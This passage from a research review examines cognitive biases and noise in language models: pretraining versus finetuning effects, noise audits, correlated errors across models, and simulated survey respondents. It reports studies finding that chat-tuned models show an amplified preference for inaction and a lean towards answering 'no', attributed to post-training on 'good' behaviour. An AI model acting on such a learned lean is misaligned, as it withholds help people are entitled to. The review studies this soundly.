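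Mistral's results suggest that a bias can also be present but hidden. When the prompt began with unrelated examples of the question format, the pretrained model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to as much as 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's 0.29 without examples. Tuning may have taught Mistral how to answer such questions and so exposed a preference it already had. The other pretrained models still had low scores with examples, so this can't explain every increase.

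### Exchanging the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the finetuning data of two models to find out which training stage determines a model's biases. They used OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which are small and old by current standards, because few developers publish the data and methods such an experiment needs. OLMo is usually finetuned on Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks.

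The researchers tuned each model on each data set three times, changing only the random seed, which affects the order of the examples and some starting values. They then measured 32 biases in the 12 resulting models, 30 of them with Malberg and colleagues' battery. Models tuned on the same data should have similar biases if the tuning data determined them, while the OLMo models should resemble each other, as should the T5 models, if pretraining did.

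Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured how well the points fell into groups:

silhouette score = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

Here a is a model's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the other group. A score of 1 means perfectly separate groups, and 0 means no separation. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 on average, compared with 0.028 for grouping by tuning data and 0.014 for random grouping. Six models that other developers built from Llama 2 and Mistral also grouped better by pretrained model than by tuning data.

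Pretraining therefore matters more than tuning data, but the groups overlap heavily. Two models with different pretraining were on average only 12% further apart than two with the same pretraining, and two models with different tuning data were 4% further apart than two with the same tuning data. Individual biases also vary, as the average scores for four of them show.

| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
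|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Status quo | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

The scores for framing and belief bias depend mostly on the pretrained model, while those for loss aversion depend on the tuning data. Chance had the largest effect on the scores for status quo bias, where the three runs of OLMo with Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27. With 32 biases and only three runs per combination of pretrained model and tuning data, some patterns will arise by chance, so the figures for any one bias are only suggestive.

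The two studies are compatible, because tuning can enlarge or expose a bias while pretraining has more influence on which biases a model ends up with. But pretraining's influence doesn't show that the biases come from human text. OLMo and T5 both learned from large amounts of human writing, yet their framing scores differ by a factor of about four and their belief-bias scores have opposite signs. If copying were the main cause, the two models should have similar biases.

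The experiment helps explain why models differ from each other, but it doesn't explain why they resemble people. If both models had copied a bias equally from human text, that bias would not have helped to separate the groups. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, either of which could affect their biases. To test copying directly, researchers would need to pretrain the same design twice, once with biased human answers in the text and once without. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different texts but judged it too expensive.

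### The same stage, opposite effects

Post-training doesn't push all models in the same direction. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, compared eleven pretrained models with their chat versions. They asked each model for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. Their score amounts to

skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

A model that gives a student a 60% chance of passing an exam and a 50% chance of not passing has a skew of +10. The formula measures whether a model gives too high a number to whichever outcome the question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimism, but the formula counts success and failure equally, so swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged. An optimistic model that always gave success 90% and failure 10% would score 0.

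Post-training lowered the skew in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. For example, Qwen3-8B went from +16.1 to +2.1, and Llama-3.2-3B from −6.4 to +18.7. The pretrained models ranged from −33.7 to +16.1, so they had not learned a common tendency from human text either. Cho and Koshiyama don't claim to know which part of post-training causes the difference between the families.

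### Inaction and the answer "no"

The best evidence that post-training can create a bias comes from moral dilemmas. People have an omission bias, a preference for letting harm happen over causing it. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a stronger omission bias in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 than in a representative sample of 285 Americans.

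The models showed the same preference for inaction when self-interest conflicted with helping others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing, such as staying in a job that helps many people.

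The models also leaned towards answering "no". Suppose an adviser is asked whether someone should leave a meeting to help a roommate, and says yes 60% of the time. A consistent adviser would say yes 40% of the time when asked whether the person should stay. If the figures are 45% and 25% instead, they add up to 30 points less than 100%, and that gap comes from a preference for "no". On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the difference due to wording averaged 4.6 points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models.

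Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. PsyPost reports that the chat version showed both biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a version researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. If the biases came from human text, the pretrained version would have shown at least the omission bias, which people also have. Cheung and colleagues attribute the biases to training the chatbot on what the company and its users considered good behaviour.

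The comparison covers only one family of models, and a pretrained model can appear unbiased because it barely responds to the question, as GPT-3 did with the decoys. That is less likely to explain Centaur's result, since Centaur was trained on people's answers in experiments. The lean towards "no" may also be limited to some subjects. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (2025) found that many models leaned towards "yes" or "maybe" on medical questions, though newer models did so less.

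Raters can cause a bias in a model without having that bias themselves. For example, a rater who dislikes reckless advice from a chatbot could reward cautious answers while making bolder choices in their own life. The model would then learn what people want from an assistant, which can differ from how they judge things themselves.

### Human feedback and human preferences

Human feedback might explain why the more advanced models tested by Bini and colleagues gave more rational answers about beliefs but tended to show more human-like preferences. Raters can recognise and reward the right answer to a probability problem, but a question about risk often has no right answer, so they may reward the choice they would make themselves.

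The certainty effect in GPT-3.5 offers some support. A version trained on instructions scored 0.24 and a later version also trained on human feedback scored 0.67, but OpenAI may have changed other things between versions. In the exchange between OLMo and T5, loss aversion varied with the tuning data even though the researchers trained the models on example answers, not ratings.

The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes contrary evidence from a large study, in which training models as assistants made them worse at simulating people. Centaur matched human behaviour much more closely, even on tasks outside its training data. The researchers recommend using pretrained models or models trained specifically to simulate behaviour.

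Human feedback might still make a few preferences more human-like while making the model less like a person overall. To test this, researchers could train copies of one model on ratings from people with different levels of loss aversion, and see whether the copies' loss aversion differs in the same way.

### Looking for biases inside a model

Researchers can also look for a bias in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B with pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt encouraged a mental shortcut and the other discouraged it. For example, one prompt included the claim that similar past cases are often a reliable guide to future performance, and the other included the claim that they aren't. A simple classifier correctly identified the kind of prompt from the activations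 alone 97.8% of the time.

The classifier may have reached this accuracy by detecting the instruction rather than a bias, because a model has to represent the difference between two instructions in order to follow them. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers used the activations to find a direction that separated the two kinds of prompt, then shifted the model's activations along it while the model answered questions. The share of biased answers fell by 26 to 32%, so these directions affect biased behaviour. But the correction for judgment biases also lowered Qwen's scores on tests of other abilities by up to 19 points.

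The directions in the two models were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01, where 1 would mean the same direction. Two models can represent the same thing along different axes, so the biases could still have a common origin. Checking for the same direction in one model before and after post-training would show more about where the bias came from.

### Whether the biases are errors

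Asking where a bias comes from assumes that the model is making a mistake. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad defines a cognitive bias as a systematic departure from a genuine standard of correctness, and argues that many alleged biases in models don't qualify. He extends existing defences of human reasoning to models, and thinks anyone who accepts those defences for people should accept them for models too.

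In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. Only the ace and the seven can break the rule, but fewer than 10% of people choose those two. More typically, they choose the ace and the two. Dasgupta and colleagues found in 2022 that the language model Chinchilla made the logical choice at most about half the time and, like people, tended to turn over the two.

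Thorstad's defence, based on work by the psychologists Oaksford and Chater, is that people and models may be testing whether aces and twos tend to go together. Suppose 10% of cards have an ace and 20% have a two, and you think it equally likely that the rule holds and that aces and twos are unrelated. If you turn over the two, you have a 50% chance of finding an ace if the rule holds and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If you turn over the seven, you have no chance of finding an ace if the rule holds and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so you usually learn little. The expected reduction in uncertainty is 0.61 bits for the ace, 0.15 for the two, 0.05 for the seven and 0.01 for the king. The typical human choice, the ace and the two, is therefore the most informative pair.

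Lin and Ng looked for availability bias in GPT-3 by training it to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five categories. In 85.2% of the data, the drugs did not interact. They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and argued that an unbiased model should choose each category 20% of the time. After training on the full data set, GPT-3 chose "no interaction" 72% of the time. Thorstad replies that a model with no other information should rely on how common each category is, so 72% is too low if anything. This defence is weaker for a version trained on only 100 examples, which chose "no interaction" 97.7% of the time.

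The last case is anchoring in computer code. Jones and Steinhardt put a tempting but wrong solution in front of a programming problem to see whether it would influence the code that models wrote. Thorstad, too, allows that some anchors carry information, and users often supply code to show what they want, so borrowing from it could be reasonable. But the prompts also described the task and gave examples of correct results, so copying lines that contradicted them would be hard to justify.

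The best reply to Thorstad is that these defences work only when the supposedly irrelevant detail carries information. In the disease problem it doesn't, because both descriptions give the same facts. Thorstad accepts this limit. In a summary of an earlier version of the paper, *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), he agrees that there is good evidence of framing effects in models and that these effects are undesirable. His defence also leaves open where a bias came from, because a model could learn a reasonable habit from human text as easily as an unreasonable one.

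### Preferring the first option

Some biases in models have no clear human source. In the *CogBias* experiments, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Qwen chose the first option in 77 to 79% of opinion questions, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 also preferred certain labels, choosing the answer labelled "B" about 77% of the time. Under one combination of labels and wording, it chose the first answer in 99.4% of cases. Asking for a justification weakened GPT-4's preference for the first answer but strengthened GPT-3's.

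People can also be sensitive to the order of options, but imitation of people doesn't easily explain why these models favour the first option while GPT-3 chose the last one in the decoy questions. If the bias came from human text, models trained on similar text should favour the same position.

Such habits can hide a human-like bias or imitate one. Suppose a model always chooses the first option in the disease problem. If the researcher always lists the certain programme first, the model will seem cautious and immune to framing. If the researcher lists it first only when the outcomes are described as lives saved, the same model will show a framing effect of 100 percentage points.

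Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up. Shuffling the options solves part of the problem, but the experiment in which GPT-3 scored −0.17 on the decoy questions already used every possible order.

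## How noisy models are

Models usually vary little when someone repeats a prompt exactly. They can vary more when the wording changes, and one model's average answer can differ from another's. Repeating a question word for word would not reveal, for example, that a model changes its answer when the options swap labels. Anyone testing the common claim that models are less noisy than people therefore has to look at each kind of noise separately.

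### Kahneman on algorithms and on ChatGPT

In 2022, Kahneman called algorithms noise-free, meaning that they give the same answer to the same question each time. He called this their main advantage over people in Contagious' *Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony on the blind spots of judgement*, an interview about the book.

Kahneman qualified the remark after ChatGPT appeared. According to *Kahneman a chatbot* (Nič, 2026), he told the Greek newspaper *Kathimerini* in May 2023 that older algorithms always gave the same answer to the same question, but that ChatGPT does not give exactly the same answer twice. He added that ChatGPT was still much less noisy than human judgment.

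Both remarks concern only occasion noise. An underwriter who quoted the same premium for the same customer every day would have no occasion noise but could still disagree with every colleague.

Occasion noise can also be large when a question has two possible answers and the model is almost evenly split between them. Nič cites work by Krügel in which ChatGPT sometimes advised sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes advised against it.

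### A noise audit of a model

In the insurance audit, many underwriters priced the same invented customers. An audit of models would replace the underwriters with several models, describe each customer in more than one way without changing the facts, and run every prompt more than once. In this invented example, two models rate the risk of insuring two customers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and wording | Customer 1, two runs | Customer 2, two runs | Average |
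|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, wording 1 | 50, 52 | 64, 66 | 58 |
| Model A, wording 2 | 44, 46 | 70, 72 | 58 |
| Model B, wording 1 | 54, 56 | 68, 70 | 62 |
| Model B, wording 2 | 48, 50 | 74, 76 | 62 |

- **Occasion noise.** Two runs of the same prompt differ by 2, so each is 1 away from their average. The occasion noise² is 1.
- **Level noise.** Model A averages 58 and Model B averages 62, so each is 2 away from their joint average. The level noise² is 4.
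- **Pattern noise.** Switching to the second wording lowers both models' ratings of the first customer by 6 and raises their ratings of the second by 6. Each wording is therefore 3 away from the middle, and the pattern noise² is 9.

The total is the variance of the eight ratings that each customer received:

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise² = 4 + 9 + 1 = 14

Someone who ran one of these prompts twice would see a difference of 2 points and might conclude that the model has almost no noise, although the test missed 13 of the 14. A real audit would need many more cases and runs, because with so few answers, chance differences between runs would also affect the estimates of level and pattern noise.

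Companies that track how often chatbots recommend their brands face the same problem. They commonly ask each question about five times and average the results, as if repetition were the only source of variation, according to *Where Does the Noise Come From?* (Żatuchin, 2026). Żatuchin divides the variance among repetition, paraphrasing, the choice of model and the language of the question, then uses the result to allocate a limited number of prompts. In the example above, averaging five runs of one prompt would reduce the noise² only from 14 to 13.2, while averaging one run of each wording would reduce it to 4.5.

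Lowering the temperature reduces occasion noise, but it can turn that noise into pattern noise. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 51% under one wording and 49% under another, and half of its users choose each wording. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of the answers at temperature 1 is 0.25, nearly all of it between runs of the same wording. Near temperature zero, the model always answers "yes" to the first wording and "no" to the second. The variance is still 0.25, but it now comes entirely from the wording, so repeating the same prompt would not reveal it.

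### Repeating the same prompt

*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared how much people and models vary in an auction game. In each of 60 rounds, a seller set a reserve price between 0 and 100, the lowest price at which the item could sell. The highest bidder paid the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever was higher. The researchers had data from 40 people and created 40 simulated sellers per model with matching details such as age, gender and field of study.

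| Seller | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 34.1 |

Feng and colleagues ran each version of the experiment three times at temperature 1, and the correlations between runs exceeded 0.99. Changing the temperature made little difference. When they showed a model the first 30 rounds of a person's prices and told it to imitate them, its prices became roughly twice as varied, but still less varied than human prices.

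The standard deviations in the table probably exaggerate the gap in noise, because they pool all sellers and rounds. They therefore include reactions to feedback and to the number of bidders, as well as lasting differences between sellers. No published study appears to have compared occasion noise directly by giving the same cases twice to the same people and twice to a model. In Vul and Pashler's experiment, at least a fifth of a person's error changed between two guesses made one right after the other, but nobody has a matching figure for a model on those questions.

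The models also responded differently from people to the number of bidders. People kept raising the reserve price as the number grew, to nearly 40 with ten bidders. The models raised it between one and four bidders, then kept it between about 20 and 26. *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, Nanyang Technological University's summary of the study, describes the models as reacting more sharply than people to small changes, but beyond four bidders they reacted less.

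In theory, the number of bidders should not affect the reserve price. In this game, the price that maximises expected revenue is 42 for one distribution of bids and 63 for the other. The models correctly set prices that did not depend on the number of bidders, but on average those prices were even further below the best price than people's were.

The worst result was GPT-4o's average reserve price of 2 with one bidder. A lone bidder pays the reserve price, so GPT-4o was offering the item for almost nothing. When most bids are low, a reserve of 2 earns about 1.5 on average, compared with about 10.5 for a reserve of 42. The mistake had little effect on GPT-4o's total profit because most rounds had more bidders, whose competition pushed up the price. In a second task, ordering newspapers before knowing the demand, the models' orders clustered near the best quantity while people's varied widely.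 Low noise therefore came with a large shared error in the auction task and a small one in the newspaper task.

A model can also be consistent without being accurate. In *A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions*, Ng, Reese and Zeneli had two models repeatedly predict the outcomes of legal cases. The predictions varied little or not at all between runs, but they were barely more accurate than chance. People can mistake consistency for accuracy in their own judgments. Kahneman told Frueh that underwriters become more confident once they agree with their own past decisions, although they never learn whether the premiums they set were right.

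Recent models still show some occasion noise when they grade text. In *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each scored the same 89 passages five times. Opus 5's scores for the same passage had a median spread of 0.71 points. Sonnet 5's scores mostly had no spread, but only because it kept scoring passages zero. A judge that gives every passage the same score has no occasion noise, but it can't distinguish good passages from bad ones. An audit should therefore compare the spread between runs with the differences between cases.

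### Changing the text but not its meaning

Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, measured how typos and slang affect models that judge text. "Noise" here means damage to the text, not variation in the judgments. One item described two employees working a double shift, one of whom was exhausted by noon, and asked who lacked stamina. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four judges, wrote the responses, and each judge classified them as supporting the first person, the second or neither. The researchers then damaged 3,822 responses without changing their meaning and counted how many verdicts changed.

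The table shows the results at the level of damage they consider closest to real user text. The last two columns are for typos, slang and missing punctuation combined.

| Judge | Verdicts changed, typos only | Verdicts changed, all damage | From neither to one person | From one person to neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 1.8% | 36 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 28 | 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 6.3% | 178 | 19 |
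| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 12.3% | 288 | 0 |

The three open models, Gemma, Qwen3 and Llama, always gave their most likely answer, so their verdicts changed because of the damage to the text, not random sampling. An audit that repeated the undamaged prompts would have found no noise in these models. GPT-5.4 changed about 2% of its verdicts whatever the type of damage, so some of those changes could be ordinary variation between runs.

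The 2% effect on the newer and larger judges is small, considering that the combined damage altered nearly half of the tokens. Ryu and colleagues didn't have people judge the damaged text, so their experiment can't show whether people would have changed fewer verdicts.

In the weaker judges, most changes went in one direction. Llama's share of "neither" verdicts fell from 55.3% to 47.8% because damaged text often changed its verdict from "neither" to one of the two people, and never the reverse. Someone using Llama to measure stereotyping in thousands of forum posts would therefore overestimate it, and averaging over more posts would not help. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must understand the whole response to decide that it supports neither person, but can pick one from a surviving fragment. They did not check whether the judges picked the person the stereotype would suggest.

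A model's preferences also depend on the form of the answer. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a forum post, describes a reversal that psychologists have also found in people. When asked to choose between two gambles, a model picks the one with the better chance of winning, but when asked for selling prices, it puts the higher price on the one with the bigger prize. The post warns against relying on the highest reasoning settings alone to fix this, and recommends testing choices and prices together when a system uses both.

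Whether this sensitivity to wording produces noise or bias depends on who writes the prompts. If thousands of users each word a question in their own way, the effects of wording vary between users and may partly cancel out. If a company builds one prompt into its product, the model is just as sensitive, but all customers get answers shaped by the same wording and share any error it causes.

### When everyone asks the same model

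Level noise between models is easy to overlook because most users see only one model at a time. In the auction game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average reserve price was about 5 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. A seller switching versions could not have predicted this drop by repeating prompts to the old one. The models judging stereotyping also differed, even on undamaged text. Llama picked the first person in 15% of the responses and the second in 30%, while GPT-5.4 picked each about 25% of the time. A model update can change the standard for all of an insurance company's customers on the same day, whereas a new underwriter changes it only for the customers they handle.

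If everyone consults the same version, level noise disappears, but they all share the model's error. Suppose 100 people estimate a quantity with independent errors, no bias and a noise² of 72. They then consult a model whose answer is 6 too high, and each person averages their own estimate with the model's.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0 | 9 |
| Noise² | 72 | 18 |
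| Mean squared error of one person | 72 | 27 |
| Mean squared error of the average of all 100 | 0.72 | 9.18 |

Each person becomes much more accurate, but the group's average becomes much less accurate. Which effect matters more depends on how people use the judgments. Sibony told Contagious that an insurer whose premiums are correct on average still loses money by setting some too high and others too low. The model helps with separate decisions like these but harms forecasts pooled from many people.

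The harm depends on the model having errors that the group doesn't share. Suppose instead that both the people and the model are 10 too high, as the common claim would predict. Consulting the model then reduces each person's squared error from 172 to 118 and barely changes the group's, from 100.72 to 100.18. A model that had inherited exactly the human bias would therefore be fairly safe for a crowd to consult, and safer than one with errors of its own, such as GPT-4o's reserve price of 2.

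### Whether different models make different mistakes

Consulting different models helps people avoid errors only if those models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
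|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

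Some of this agreement may have other causes. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so the proper comparison is with how often two people make the same mistake.

An earlier analysis, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question.

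Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of two models from different companies, each of average accuracy, correlated at about 0.65. By the formula for averaging correlated judges, even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only about 1.5 independent ones. The true number of independent models may be higher, because the researchers calculated every model's error against the same human rating. If that rating was unusually harsh, all the models appear too generous, which raises the correlation.

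They then simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model and it ranked applicants the same way each time, 75% would get none. Some of the agreement between models must reflect real differences between applicants, so the gap between 0.3% and 20% is not all error. But an applicant whom one model underrates will often do badly with the others too.

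### Crowds of models and crowds of simulated people

Pooling several models' answers can still improve on a single model's. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) combined twelve models' forecasts on 31 yes-or-no questions about future events. The combined forecast was about as accurate as a human crowd's, though 31 questions are too few to detect a modest difference.

The models also leaned towards "yes": their probabilities were too high on average. Arbuzov's catalogue of judging systems includes this kind of outcome, in which averaging removes the noise but leaves a shared tendency to agree. A forecaster who knew about this bias could subtract it if it was similar across questions.

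When one model plays many people, their answers may have no noise to average away. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai found that their simulated people gave near-perfect, nearly identical estimates, which they called a hyper-accuracy distortion.

When every member of a simulated crowd gives the same answer, the average is no more accurate than a single member's answer, so the simulation shows no wisdom-of-crowds effect. If a model simulated Galton's 787 fairgoers and they all answered 1,198 pounds, they would be exactly right about the ox's weight, but the simulation wouldn't show how scattered guesses produced an accurate median. If their answer were wrong, all 787 would share the error, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look more certain.

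## Differences between people that are not noise

Differences in taste are not noise. When two underwriters quote different premiums for the same customer, a model that replaces both with a single figure removes an error. But a model that gives two people the same opinion of jazz removes the differences that a survey of musical taste is meant to measure.

This matters for simulated respondents, also called silicon samples. A researcher gives a model many personas (descriptions of people) and asks it to answer survey questions as each person would. The answers usually vary less than people's do. Someone who accepts the common claim would interpret this as a loss of noise. As with the underwriters, researchers can check whether the lost variation was noise only if people answer the same questions at least twice.

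### Splitting an answer into parts

Suppose people rate things from 0 to 100, and the average rating is 50 for jazz and 60 for coriander. Ana rates jazz 72 one month and 68 the next, and she rates coriander 52 and then 48. Her ratings split into four parts.

| Part | Jazz | Coriander |
|---|---|---|
| Item mean: everyone's average | 50 | 60 |
| Person signal: how high Ana's ratings are in general | +5 | +5 |
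| Person-by-item signal: her lasting reaction to this item | +15 | −15 |
| Noise: what changes between months | +2, then −2 | +2, then −2 |

If Ana were an underwriter and these were premiums, the +5 would contribute to level noise, the +15 and −15 to stable pattern noise, and the last row to occasion noise. All three would be unwanted. For a question of taste, only the last row is noise, and the two rows above it are stable individual differences. The arithmetic is the same, so a statistician can't tell from the numbers alone which variation a model should remove.

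### How much of a person the model recovers

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, applied this division to Twin-2K-500, a public data set of 2,058 people's answers to more than 500 questions. The participants answered some of the questions again after about four weeks. For 49 questions with ordered answers, Ahn and colleagues compared people's answers with those of GPT-4.1-mini. They gave the model each participant's demographics and earlier answers on personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, but not the answers it had to predict.

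| Part of the variance around item means | Share | How much the model recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | About a third |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | About a tenth |
| Noise | 38.8% | Nobody can predict it |

The two stable parts add up to 61.2%, so most of the variation between people in these data is not noise. Some of the remaining 38.8% may also be real changes of mind over the four weeks. But if some participants remembered their first answers and repeated them, opinions would look more stable than they are.

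Most of the stable differences between people are specific to the question. Knowing that Ana generally gives high ratings does little to predict her rating of coriander. Her earlier rating of coriander helps much more. Participants' earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal.

Ahn and colleagues scored the model on individual differences alone by subtracting the item mean from both the human answer and the model's prediction, then squaring the correlation between the results. A perfect predictor of people's stable opinions would score 61.2% in these data. GPT-4.1-mini scored 5.28%, about a twelfth of that.

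They also compared models with a rule that ignores the individual and predicts the average of other people's answers to the question. The table shows this comparison in four data sets, using predictions or models that earlier studies released. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but its definition varies between data sets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Data set | Accuracy of model | Accuracy of item mean | Individual differences explained by model |
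|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy (18 studies of consumers and citizens) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 (social science experiments) | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean did better every time. The comparison was unequal, because the item mean used other people's answers to the same question, while the model had to guess both the average and how the individual departed from it. Someone who already has those answers also has less need for a simulation. The comparison still shows that a score of 75 out of 100 can be reached without knowing anything about the person. Ahn and colleagues found that only six of 52 studies that applied simulated respondents compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported the item mean as a baseline.

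Richer personas helped a little. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of individual differences with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record of earlier answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. The records contained more predictive information than the models used. In Twin-2K-500, a simple regression that learned from other participants' answers to each question explained 15.4% of individual differences.

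Whether a persona helps seems to depend on the question. On ten questions about support for policies, the model recovered person-by-item signal equal to 13.4% of the variance around the item means. On the other 29 questions, it recovered 0.4%, although people's stable differences were nearly as large. The personas may have contained little relevant to those questions, or the model may have failed to use the relevant information.

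Fine-tuning a model on human answers can make it nearly match the spread of those answers without making it better at predicting individuals. In the Megastudy, fine-tuning raised the typical spread of answers to a question from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the model's recovery of the person-by-item signal fell from 4.3% of the variance to 1.7%, and its average error on the item means rose from 8.6 points to 20.3.

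### How much variation a noise-free model should keep

If a model removed all the noise and kept every stable difference, its answers would still vary less than people's. In Twin-2K-500, its answers would have 61.2% of the human variance, which is about 78% of the human standard deviation (√0.612 ≈ 0.78).

This figure gives a rough test of the common claim that models average away human noise. In Twin-2K-500, the model's answers typically had 58% of the human standard deviation, or about a third of the variance. The missing two-thirds is too much to be noise alone. The remaining variation also mostly failed to match the right people, since the model's answers explained only 5.3% of the differences between them.

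Other simulated samples lose much more of the variation between people. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer as 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken part in the World Values Survey. Each persona contained 14 demographic details, and the model answered 30 times per persona at temperature 1. Its averages were off by about 0.4 human standard deviations, which Lam and colleagues call moderately faithful. But the standard deviation of its answers was only about 24% of the human one, whether the model answered the questions in small groups or all at once.

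A standard deviation 24% as large as the human one means a variance about 6% as large. Noise could explain such a loss only if it made up some 94% of the variance between people. For some questions, the model removed the variation completely. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), Singaporeans gave benefits fraud an average of 2.5, with a standard deviation of 2.2. All the simulated Singaporeans answered 1. Some people may have misread the scale or answered carelessly, but surely some Singaporeans have at least a little sympathy for someone who claims a benefit they aren't due. The model did much better on homosexuality, where it kept about 70% of the human standard deviation.

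This loss matters for many practical questions, though it may not matter to someone who needs only the average. Suppose half of a shop's customers buy two packs of noodles and the other half buy ten. A model that predicts six packs for everyone gets the average right, but it would mislead a manager who wants to know how many customers would use a discount on ten packs.

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, found a similar problem with hypothetical noodle purchases. They used an unpublished Korean survey from 2010, which models are unlikely to have been trained on. In it, 52 people in their twenties said what they would buy under 12 promotions. The researchers measured the distance between the human and simulated distributions as the average number of packs each answer would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. In the example above, that distance is four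 packs.

| Source of predictions | Error in average number of packs | Distance from human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Human average for each promotion, given to everyone | 0 | 2.67 |
| Human answers pooled over all promotions | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Qwen3-VL-8B had the most accurate averages of the ten models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the human distribution, even though the error in its averages was twice as large. Choosing a model by its averages would therefore have led to a worse prediction of how purchases vary. No model came as close as the pooled human answers, which ignore the promotion. The pooled answers had some advantage, because they came from the same 52 people and the promotions changed those people's answers only modestly.

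### Answers that follow the persona too closely

The size of the spread doesn't show what the answers depend on. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, studied this using data from 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They wrote a persona for each respondent from 31 of that person's answers: country, nine facts about their life, and how much they cared about 21 values, such as tradition or protecting nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each respondent.

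Suchecki and Florès used the same kind of regression to predict the human and simulated answers from the 31 attributes. The table splits the variance of each set of answers into the part the regression could predict from the persona and the part it couldn't. The unit is the variance of people's answers, so the human column adds up to 1.

| Part of the variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
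|---|---|---|---|
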